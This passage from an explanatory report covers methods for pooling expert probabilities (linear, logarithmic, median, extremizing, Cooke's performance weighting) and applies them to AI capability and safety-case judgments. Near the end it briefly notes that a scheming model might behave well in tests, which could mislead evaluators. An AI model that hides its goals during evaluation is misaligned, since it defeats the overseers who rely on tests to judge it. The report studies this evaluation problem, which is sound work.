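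*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classified the solutions known by then and annotated the literature. More recent surveys are *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024). Much of the theory consists of listing properties a good rule should have and proving which formulas have them.

### Four averages

Linear pooling multiplies each expert's probability by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Equal weighting gives the example panel (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.90)/3 = 0.417. An analyst can also weight experts unequally, for instance by their performance on questions with known answers.

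Logarithmic pooling, also known as geometric pooling, has two steps:

1. For each possible answer, raise every evaluator's probability to the power of that evaluator's weight and multiply the results.
2. Divide by the total, so that the pooled probabilities sum to 1.

With three equal weights, the first step is to take cube roots. For "crosses", the cube root of 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.90 is 0.300, and for "does not cross", the cube root of 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.10 is 0.408. These add up to 0.708, so the second step divides each by 0.708, giving 0.424 and 0.576. An analyst who skipped the second step would report 0.30 for crossing and leave 0.29 of the probability unassigned.

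For a question with two answers, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result. The three evaluators' odds of crossing, *p*/(1 − *p*), are 0.18, 0.25 and 9. Their geometric mean is 0.735, which converts to a probability of 0.735/1.735, again 0.424.

The median is the middle value, 0.20. The table shows how the averages respond when only evaluator 3's verdict changes.

| Evaluator 3's probability of crossing | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
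|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.9999 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

In the first row, every evaluator thinks the model is probably below the threshold, while in the last, one is almost certain that it is above. The median is the same because it depends on how many verdicts lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. This protects the result from a typing error or one unreasonable evaluator, but a single changed verdict can still move the median a long way when the panel is closely split. If eight members of a panel of fifteen say 0.20 and seven say 0.99, the median is 0.20. If one of the eight switches to 0.99, the median rises to 0.99.

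Median probabilities also don't have to sum to 1. Suppose three evaluators each put 0.8 on a different level of uplift (none, moderate or severe) and 0.1 on each of the other two. The median for every level is 0.1, so the medians sum to 0.3.

### Merging outcomes

Under logarithmic pooling, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the possible answers. Suppose three evaluators each put 0.98 on a different level of uplift ("none", "moderate" or "severe") and 0.01 on each of the others. Pooling over the three levels gives "severe" a probability of one third. If the developer first merges "none" and "moderate" into "not severe", the evaluators' probabilities for "severe" are still 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, but the logarithmic pool gives it only 0.15. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses an example of this kind. Linear pooling gives one third either way.

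Logarithmic pooling can change a probability that all the experts agree on. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people agree that the chance of no rain is 0.5 but disagree about how heavy any rain would be. Logarithmic pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the chance of no rain to about 0.515 (rounded to 0.52 in the book).

Linear pooling alone avoids both effects. A theorem from 1980–81 by János Aczél, Carl Wagner and Kevin McConway shows that, when there are more than two possible states of the world, it is the only rule that leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and makes each event's pooled probability depend solely on the experts' probabilities for that event. One practical benefit, Dietrich and List point out, is that nobody can alter the group's probability for one event by adding other events to the agenda or removing them.

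### Learning from new evidence

Linear pooling does worse when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose two evaluators are about to see whether a model passes a hard laboratory-planning test. Evaluator A gives the model a 0.8 probability of passing and, if it passes, a 0.9 probability of crossing the threshold. Evaluator B's figures are 0.2 and 0.3. The model then passes.

If both evaluators update on the pass and the analyst then averages their probabilities of crossing, the result is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60. If the analyst averages first, the group's probability of a pass is 0.5, and its probability of both a pass and crossing is (0.72 + 0.06)/2 = 0.39. Updating on the pass then raises the group's probability of crossing to 0.39/0.5 = 0.78. Logarithmic pooling over all the combinations of passing and crossing gives 0.66 in either order.

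Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that logarithmic pooling is the only such rule under certain regularity conditions, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes every rule with the property. Dietrich and List worry that under other rules somebody could steer the group by choosing when to disclose information. In the example, a developer that controlled when the evaluators learned of the pass could choose between 0.60 and 0.78.

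Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts against linear pooling. Averaging before updating has the same effect as updating first and then averaging with a weight of 0.8 on A instead of 0.5, and A did predict the result better. That seems a fair defence if the analyst intends the shift in weight, though one correct prediction is weak evidence of expertise.

The more serious drawback of logarithmic pooling is that one extreme judgment can determine the result. If evaluator 1 lowered 0.15 to 0.0001, the panel's logarithmic pool would fall from 0.42 to 0.06, while its mean would fall only to 0.37. If one evaluator gives a probability of exactly 0, the pool is 0 whatever the other two give, unless one of them gives exactly 1, which makes the pool undefined. Dempster's rule has the same problem with empty boxes because both rules multiply.

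### No rule has every property

Elkin and Pettigrew note that the theorems exclude any rule that outputs a single probability, preserves unanimity, treats each event separately, is externally Bayesian and does not just copy one expert's opinion. Dietrich and List conclude that there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach, and that the choice depends on what the result is for and what the experts know.

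The usual rules can also make two events dependent in the pooled probabilities even when every expert considers them independent. This matters a good deal for safety cases. Suppose harm requires both a monitoring system and an emergency shutdown to fail. One evaluator gives each failure a probability of 0.1, another gives each 0.5, and both regard the failures as independent. Their probabilities of harm are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. If the analyst instead averages the evaluators' probabilities for each failure first, each failure gets 0.3, and multiplying these gives a 0.09 probability of harm.

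The correct figure is 0.13 if one evaluator is right about the whole system and nobody knows which, because the two safeguards are then probably both good or both bad. Averaging the probabilities for each part of the argument and then multiplying would understate the danger. Elkin and Pettigrew show how this kind of inconsistency can lose money. In their example, two people average their beliefs about a coin toss and the weather but still treat the two events as unrelated, and a bookmaker can trade four bets with them that lose them $52.50 whatever happens.

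### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

When every expert gives a probability of 0.9, Dietrich and List say that the panel's probability should depend on where the experts' opinions came from. If all the experts have the same evidence and read it in the same way, the panel has no reason to differ from them. If each has separate evidence that raised a much lower starting probability to 0.9, the panel as a whole knows more than any member, and its probability should be above 0.9.

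For separate evidence they recommend multiplicative pooling. The analyst multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them and then corrects for the starting probability, or prior, so that it counts only once. With a shared prior and *n* experts, the pooled odds are the product of the experts' odds divided by the prior odds to the power *n* − 1. Three evaluators who all say 0.20 can produce very different results:

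| What the evaluators relied on | Pooled probability of crossing |
|---|---|
| The same evidence | 0.20 |
| Separate evidence, prior of 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Separate evidence, prior of 0.1 | 0.56 |

In the second row, each evaluator found evidence that favours "does not cross" by four to one, so the combined odds against crossing are 64 to 1. In the third row, each evaluator began at 0.1 and found evidence that *raised* the probability to 0.20. Together, these three separate reasons for concern make crossing more likely than not, even though no evaluator thinks it is.

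Forecasters often use a simpler correction called extremizing, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the example panel's odds of 0.735 gives odds of 0.54, which lowers the probability from 0.42 to 0.35. Cubing the odds lowers the probability to 0.28, the same result as the multiplicative pool with a prior of 0.5. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

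*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a second justification. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to pull the mean towards 0.5. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of log odds. The paper's other reason is that forecasters move their forecasts towards 0.5 because they know they lack some of the available information, which affects all three averages.

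Extremizing is wrong when the experts share their evidence because, like Dempster's rule, it counts that evidence several times. It can also push the average in the wrong direction. In the third row of the table, moving the low average towards 0 would treat three warnings as reassurance. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends a version that accounts for how often similar questions have turned out positive. Capability thresholds have a short history and developers often redefine them, so they provide little basis for estimating that frequency.

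An unadjusted average also loses information when the experts' evidence really is separate. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine one person who sees 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another who sees 80 heads in 200 other tosses. Logarithmic pooling of their opinions about the coin's bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 150 tosses, which is only half the evidence they have between them. Elkin and Pettigrew add that it would have been easier to ask each person for their evidence.

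A more thorough approach treats the verdicts as data and updates on them with Bayes' rule. This requires a model of how likely each set of verdicts would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on one. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found that this approach gives the same answer as logarithmic pooling under restrictive conditions, including a common prior.

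### Agreement for opposite reasons

An average can hide disagreement about the reasons for a conclusion as well as about the conclusion itself. Suppose two evaluators both call a model safe, but A thinks the model is incapable and B thinks its safeguards hold. Harm requires both a capable model and failed safeguards, and each evaluator treats these two conditions as independent.

| | Model is capable | Safeguards fail | Both |
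|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Evaluator B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds for the last column are all 0.045, and so is every weighted average. A reader would see that the two experts agree the model is more than 95% likely to be safe, but not that A thinks the safeguards are nearly worthless and B thinks the model is dangerous without them. If A is right about the safeguards and B about the capabilities, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If A is right about the capabilities and B about the safeguards, it is 0.0025.

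The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objected to the principle that society should adopt any preference its members all share, because the principle applies whether or not they share the reasons for it.

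People can also agree on a choice while holding different beliefs and different values. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two friends want to see a film called *Ocean*. One likes nature documentaries and thinks it is probably one, while the other likes heist films and thinks it is probably a heist film. Each friend assigns going an expected value of 1. If they average their beliefs to 50–50, going has an expected value of −1 by either friend's tastes, so the group would stay at home even though both want to go. A 1995 theorem by Mongin shows that when values differ as well as beliefs, no rule for pooling beliefs into a single probability can always prevent this.

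Logarithmic pooling partly exposes the problem in the safety example if the analyst applies it to all four combinations of capability and safeguards, which gives a probability of harm of 0.17 instead of 0.045. A reader still can't tell why from that number, and calculating it requires separate judgments on capability and safeguards, which the developer could simply publish.

### Expertise that differs by question

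The choice between 0.045 and 0.81 depends largely on what each expert knows. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, gives a similar example involving two members of a central bank's committee. Laura, a labour economist, gives a 0.9 probability that a rate rise would have little effect on the labour market and a 0.1 probability that it would have little effect on real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives the reverse. Both put the chance of little effect on either sector at 0.09, although using each member's estimate for their own field would give a much higher figure.

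Linear pooling can't give each expert more weight in their own field, because it uses the same weight for an expert across all events. Dietrich and List explain that if weights varied by event, the pooled probabilities might no longer add up correctly.

Hill therefore asks experts for their confidence as well as their probabilities. Each expert gives a series of nested sets of probabilities. The narrowest set is the expert's best guess, and the expert holds each wider set with more confidence. To combine the opinions, the analyst widens the experts' sets until they overlap, so that everyone gives up the beliefs they hold least firmly. A formula, such as an average, then turns the experts' confidence levels at each point of overlap into a confidence level for the group.

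Familiar pooling rules are special cases of this approach. If confidence falls with the squared distance from an expert's best guess, and the analyst averages the experts' confidence levels, the group's best guess is the linear pool. Other measures of distance give the logarithmic pool. The analyst can also make an expert's confidence fall faster on some questions than on others. In the safety example, suppose B counts nine times as much as A on capability, A counts nine times as much as B on safeguards, and harm itself has no separate weight. Each part then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, and the probability of harm is at least 0.63 however the two parts are related.

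Hill's method does not always preserve disagreement. Suppose each member of the example panel, at a high level of confidence, would accept any probability within 0.4 of their own. With squared distances and averaged confidence levels, the group's range at that level is 0.21 to 0.62, while a unanimous panel at 0.42 would have a range of 0.02 to 0.82. The split panel appears more sure of its compromise because its members had to give up more to reach it, and the formula treats the probabilities that remain as better supported. If the analyst takes the lowest confidence level instead of the average, the group's best guess becomes the set of all three original verdicts instead of a single number.

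### Reporting a set or a range

A panel can also report such a set without taking confidence into account. The simplest way is to list the distinct verdicts, here 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90. Another is to report the full range from 0.15 to 0.90. Both methods are externally Bayesian and treat each event separately. No rule that produces a single number has both properties unless it always adopts the same expert's verdict. The list has every property Elkin and Pettigrew assess, while the full range fails only on independence.

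The list shows the disagreement better than the range does. It shows that nobody on the panel gave a probability between 0.20 and 0.90, while the range can suggest that someone gave 0.5. Neither shows how many evaluators hold each view unless the developer includes the count.

Both are easy to manipulate. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who submits an unsupported extreme can stretch a range to 0.01–0.99. The method has no agreed way to give that expert less weight. Honest ignorance can also widen the range. If the example panel's ignorance could go entirely to either answer, the overall range would be 0 to 1, which excludes nothing, although the three evaluators' separate intervals would still show a gap between 0.4 and 0.8.

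### Deciding with a split panel

The usual objection to wide ranges is that they don't tell anyone what to do. Whether that is true depends on the stakes. Suppose stronger safeguards cost 1 unit, and releasing a model that crosses the threshold without them costs *L* units. An evaluator with probability *p* of crossing favours stronger safeguards if *pL* is more than 1. There are several ways to turn three such evaluators into one decision:

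- An averaging rule uses the mean, 0.417, or the median, 0.20.
- A precautionary rule compares the worst expected outcome of each option, which here means using 0.90.
- A unanimity rule, which decision theorists call maximality, rejects an option only if every probability in the set favours another one.

| Loss *L* | Mean | Median | Precautionary | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Standard | Standard | Standard |
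| 2 | Standard | Standard | Stronger | Undecided |
| 4 | Stronger | Standard | Stronger | Undecided |
| 10 | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |

At *L* = 2, the standard safeguards have an expected loss of 0.83 under the averaging rule. This is less than the certain loss of 1 from the stronger safeguards, so the rule favours keeping the standard ones. Under the precautionary rule, the expected loss is 1.8, which favours the stronger ones. The unanimity rule gives no answer because evaluators 1 and 2 favour one option and evaluator 3 favours the other.

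The rules lead to different decisions only when *L* is between about 1.1 and 6.7. Above that range, even evaluator 1, the least worried, would choose stronger safeguards. So when the possible harm is catastrophic and the safeguards require only a modest sacrifice, a panel can disagree widely about the probability and still agree on the action. The disagreement is an obstacle when the safeguards require a very large sacrifice, for example when the only adequate one is not to release the model.

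The precautionary rule has the opposite fault to the median, because it uses only the highest estimate. Evaluators 1 and 2 can give any probability up to 0.90 without affecting the decision, whereas under the median evaluator 3 can move from 0.25 to 0.9999 without affecting it. On a panel of thirty, one evaluator at 0.90 would outweigh twenty-nine at 0.01, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an estimate that high. A developer that adopted this rule would also have a reason to choose evaluators it expected to give low probabilities, even if others had more expertise.

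## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

Equal weighting assumes that evaluator 3 is as good a judge as evaluators 1 and 2. Performance weighting tests that assumption. The analyst asks every expert a set of calibration questions and gives more weight to those who answer them well. These questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

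The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, foodborne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It scores how well experts know the limits of their own knowledge, so an expert whose ranges accurately reflect their uncertainty can outscore one whose best guesses are closer to the truth.

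### From ten answers to a weight

Experts answer each question with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile, and likewise for the other two. For example, an expert asked what percentage of test runs a model completed might answer 10, 25 and 60. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has implicitly assigned probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

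Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. With *M* questions, the first score, statistical accuracy, takes three steps:

1. Count how many true answers fell in each interval and divide by *M*. This gives four shares, s₁ to s₄.
2. Compare these with the expected shares p₁ to p₄ (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) by computing D = 2*M* × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). An empty interval adds nothing.
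3. Find the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least D. This is the score, *C*. Roughly, it is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right.

With ten questions, the ideal counts would be 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, which nobody can achieve. The best possible score is therefore 0.83.

| True answers in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | D | Statistical accuracy |
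|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row is badly overconfident, because six of ten answers fell outside ranges that should miss only one in ten. (Hanea and Nane report this score as on the order of 0.01, but their formula gives 0.0018.) The fourth expert missed four. Accurate ranges would miss at least four only about 1.3% of the time, but this expert still scores above the customary 5% limit, so ten questions can reveal little besides gross overconfidence.

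Very wide ranges are likely to contain the true value but are uninformative, so the second score measures informativeness. For one question it is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of a background range that the expert's interval i covers. The background range normally runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extended if necessary to include the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. For percentages, the analyst can use 0 to 100. On that range, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score in this example. The expert's informativeness, *I*, is the average over all the questions.

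An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I* if *C* is at least some cut-off α, and is zero otherwise. Suppose the first expert in the table gave the wide ranges and the last gave the narrow ones. Their values of *C* × *I* are 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002, so the first would get about 220 times the weight of the second even without a cut-off. Such large differences are typical because statistical accuracy often varies by a factor of ten thousand within a panel, while informativeness rarely varies by more than a factor of three.

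The cut-off encourages honesty because, with it, experts get their best long-run score by stating what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its value. Analysts often choose 0.05 or 0.01, or they try every possible value and keep the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the calibration questions. According to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022), this optimisation typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

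### The example panel with weights

The classical model is designed for estimates of quantities. Its version for yes-or-no questions needs many more calibration questions, has seen little use and is missing from the standard software. A developer would therefore have to restate its threshold as a number, for instance that at least 30% of novices can complete a certain laboratory plan with the model's help. Each evaluator's distribution for that percentage then gives a probability that the threshold is crossed, and the analyst can combine these probabilities in a weighted average.

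Suppose the example panel's distributions imply the usual 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, and the three evaluators are equally informative. With a cut-off of 0.01, the result depends on how they did on ten calibration questions:

| Calibration results | Weights of evaluators 1, 2 and 3 | Pooled probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| All three: 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Evaluator 3: 1, 6, 2, 1; the others: 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.31 |
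| Evaluator 3: 3, 2, 2, 3; the others: 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.18 |
| Evaluators 1 and 2: 3, 2, 2, 3; evaluator 3: 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 |

In the third row, changing the dissenter's estimate from 0.90 to 0.10 would not change the result. In the fourth row, the result equals the dissenter's estimate, and the majority's estimates have no effect.

The second row is more troubling because the difference between 0.83 and 0.39 means almost nothing. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts whose answers to ten questions differ only in four medians, which one expert got exactly right. The scoring counts a truth that equals the median as falling below it, so this expert's counts were 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score was 0.39, while the other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against interpreting such differences, but the weights are still proportional to the scores. On the example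 panel, this difference cuts the dissenter's weight from 0.33 to 0.19.

Defenders of the model reply that an expert with zero weight still contributes. Every expert's answers help set the background range, and the study report records their reasons. Hanea and Nane describe an earlier ice-sheet study in which removing one zero-weighted expert would have lowered the combined panel's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. Cooke adds that the other experts have usually already supplied what a zero-weighted expert knows. That may be true of someone in the majority, but it is much less plausible for a lone dissenter, whose view nobody else supplied.

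When several experts keep their weight, the pooled distribution can show a split that a single probability can't. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging their distributions puts half the probability at each end, so the graph has two humps. Averaging their percentiles instead gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert put significant probability. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". Reporting only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the pooled distribution also hides the two humps, although the range stays wide.

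### Performance on past panels

The case for testing experts is strong. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. In a later, larger collection, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) found that 133 of 516 experts passed at the 5% level. If the 16 Anthropic employees who judged Claude Opus 4.6 had resembled these experts, about four would have passed.

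*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weighting with equal weighting on the same 33 studies, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. Performance weighting scored higher on accuracy times informativeness in all but one study, and its score was 3.4 times as high on average. But this comparison was in-sample, meaning that the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result.

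In a more cautious in-sample count, Hanea and Nane compared only statistical accuracy across 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, and treated small differences as ties. Performance weighting was more accurate in 32 studies and equal weighting in 5, with 26 ties.

A proper test would compare both methods on the questions the experts were hired to answer. Those answers seldom arrive in time, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation. In a study with ten calibration questions, they set the weights on eight, tested the result on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.001. The average advantage of performance weighting was a factor of 1.4, down from 3.4 without cross-validation.

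Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them, by an average factor of 1.6. Its advantage was largest where the panel had one outstanding expert. The factor was 2.1 when the top scorer's statistical accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 otherwise.

These wins come from narrower ranges. On the test questions, performance weighting was less statistically accurate than equal weighting, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but its higher informativeness made up for this. In the 33 earlier studies, it was about twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest, since a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. However, tests on two or three questions can rarely detect poor accuracy, so they are weak evidence of how often the narrower ranges miss. Someone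 planning a budget may accept a small loss of accuracy for a range half as wide, but in a safety case, a range that is too narrow is usually a worse mistake than one that is too wide.

Best guesses improved as well, though by less than reported. The average of the experts' medians had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted median. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction. Equal weighting of the experts' full distributions already reduced the error by 32% from the same baseline, so most of the benefit came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which a developer could do without calibration questions. In one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equally weighted and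 performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200.

Weighting also cannot make a panel accurate when all its experts are wrong. Cooke's 2022 table of 58 studies includes a five-member panel on antibiotic resistance in Spain. Its statistical accuracy was 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

### Doubts about the gains

Robert Clemen first asked whether the classical model's advantage held for questions that weren't used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weighting had the advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same approach, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not in a later analysis of 40.

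Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In their example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads and the other gives it 0.2. The coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so both experts deserve the same weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The reweighted pair then gives tails a probability of only 0.32, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Over ten tosses, this makes the pair look about a hundred times worse than it is. Colson and Cooke also point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those of the standard software.

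The bias is real, but it arises because a single question can change the weights so much, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. Asking one different question could therefore have noticeably changed a panel's verdict.

Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow, among others, have also raised the possibility that high scores are due to luck. Experts get tired or distracted, and a particular set of questions may suit some of them. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took the experts' answers to each question in a study and assigned them at random to imaginary experts, which removed any lasting difference between people. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the scores with those of the real panels.

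If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. The worst scorers in the real panels also did worse than shuffling could easily produce. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about one study in five.

This is convincing evidence that experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the view that equal weighting is at least as good, but that doesn't follow, because ten questions may measure the differences too poorly for the weights to help. The shuffling also uses only the calibration questions, so it can't show that the best scorers would do best on the questions that matter.

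Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle the value of unequal weights. Cooke has co-written most of the large validation studies, and nearly all the data come from panels that used his method, so more independent tests would help. The existing evidence still favours unequal weights for quantities that resemble the calibration questions, but the advantage is moderate and consists mainly of narrower ranges.

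### Twenty experts on the ice sheets

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) shows how weighting can affect a real disagreement among experts. Researchers have since rerun the study with AI models in the experts' place. For the original, Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, held two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London. The 22 specialists who took part estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For warming of 5°C, the headline estimate for 2100 was a median of 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

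Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* that two of the 22 experts had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline, so the analysts excluded their answers. The other 20 answered 16 calibration questions, and their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.52 down to 0.00000001. Eight scored above the cut-off of 0.01, and the other twelve got no weight. Two of the eight together held 58% of the weight.

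The optimised cut-off would have kept only those two. Judging by how the appendix numbers the experts, both had attended the Washington workshop, so nobody from the European workshop would have had any weight. The pair scored only slightly better than the weighted eight (0.491 against 0.480), and the analysts chose the eight to make the result more widely representative.

The appendix also reports equal-weighted results, both for all 20 experts and for the eight. Its percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the calculation for all 20 treats the ice sheets as independent and the one for the eight does not. The means are comparable, since the mean of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. These are the means for warming of 5°C, before the analysts added the baseline trend (about 8 cm by 2100):

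| Combination | Experts with weight | Mean rise by 2100 (cm) | Mean rise by 2300 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone | 20 | 86 | 447 |
| Equal weights, those above the cut-off | 8 | 63 | 316 |
| Performance weights, those above the cut-off | 8 | 59 | 287 |
| Performance weights, optimised cut-off | 2 | 56 | 286 |

Excluding the twelve experts below the cut-off lowered the estimate for 2100 by 23 cm, and weighting the remaining eight by their scores lowered it by only 4 cm more.

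The table also shows a split that does not appear in any of the pooled results. If all 20 experts average 86 cm and the eight average 63 cm, the excluded twelve must average about 101 cm. The majority of the panel therefore expected, on average, about 60% more than the minority whose views became the headline result.

The minority may well be right, though nobody will know until 2100. Most of the other twelve were extremely overconfident on the calibration questions, and equal weighting of all 20 had a statistical accuracy of 0.13, compared with 0.63 for the weighted eight. But a coastal planner who is more worried about underestimating sea-level rise than overestimating it would want to know that most of the specialists expected a larger rise.

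Bamber and colleagues published each expert's scores and weight in an appendix, and the individual answers are available online. Leaving out any one expert barely changed the weighted panel's scores. But the weights varied widely when Cooke and colleagues cross-validated the study, setting the weights on 13 of the 16 questions in all 560 possible ways. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of them had no weight in some versions and all of it in others, depending on which three questions were left out. (These weights came from the optimised cut-off, which is less stable than the one Bamber and colleagues used.) Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but can't validate the weights in a particular study.

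### Calibration questions for AI

None of the system cards or outside reviews described earlier weights its experts by their answers to calibration questions. METR doubted whether Anthropic's survey respondents were well calibrated, and such questions would have been a direct way to check.

For dangerous capabilities, suitable questions do exist. Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by whether they concern the same subject as the real question and whether the answer is still to come. For a panel that judges how much a model helps with biological weapons, the four types might look like this:

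| Type | Ranking | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, answer still to come | Most desirable | What share of novices in next month's trial will finish the task with the model's help? |
| Same subject, answer exists but is unpublished | Reasonable | What share finished it in an unpublished trial of the previous model? |
| Related subject, answer still to come | Reasonable | What will the model score on a new, held-out test of laboratory troubleshooting? |
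| Related subject, answer exists | Last resort | What did an older model score on such a test? |

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions for a workshop of a day or more. A developer that tests every new model could probably collect that many, but several difficulties are specific to AI.

One difficulty is keeping the answers secret from the experts being weighted. The people who know a model best are often those who ran the tests, so they already know the answers. The developer would have to use results from elsewhere or exclude its best-informed staff. By choosing the questions, it would also influence how much each expert's opinion counts, so an outsider such as METR would be a better choice to set them.

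The accuracy score is also calculated as if the questions were independent. If all ten concern one new model that turns out much stronger than expected, an evaluator's 95th percentile might be too low on every question. The formula would count this as ten separate failures and give a score below one in a trillion, although the evaluator was surprised only once. A colleague who always expects models to be strong would score well and might receive all the weight. The weights would then depend on how strong one model turned out to be, and they could reverse with the next model. Using questions about many models, developers and kinds of task would reduce the problem.

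Skill on the calibration questions may also fail to carry over to the real one. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who do well at one type of task will do well at another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A safety case with several safeguards requires both skills, because someone has to judge whether the safeguards would fail together.

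Alignment claims are even harder to turn into questions with known answers. No one can check within a month whether Google DeepMind was right to claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. An analyst could ask evaluators to predict how often a model will break its instructions in a forthcoming test, but a scheming model might behave well in tests, so the evaluators who predict the results best could be the ones who wrongly believe it isn't scheming.

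For rare catastrophes, the obstacle is the number of questions needed. With ten questions, an average of only half a true answer will fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile, and Cooke notes that the usual rule of thumb is five in each interval, or at the very least one. The seven-part cyber argument in the first section needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. An expert who is right to be that confident will be wrong about once in 140 such claims, so checking would take at least 140 questions to expect one error and about 700 to expect five.

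## Experiments on Delphi and other structured group methods

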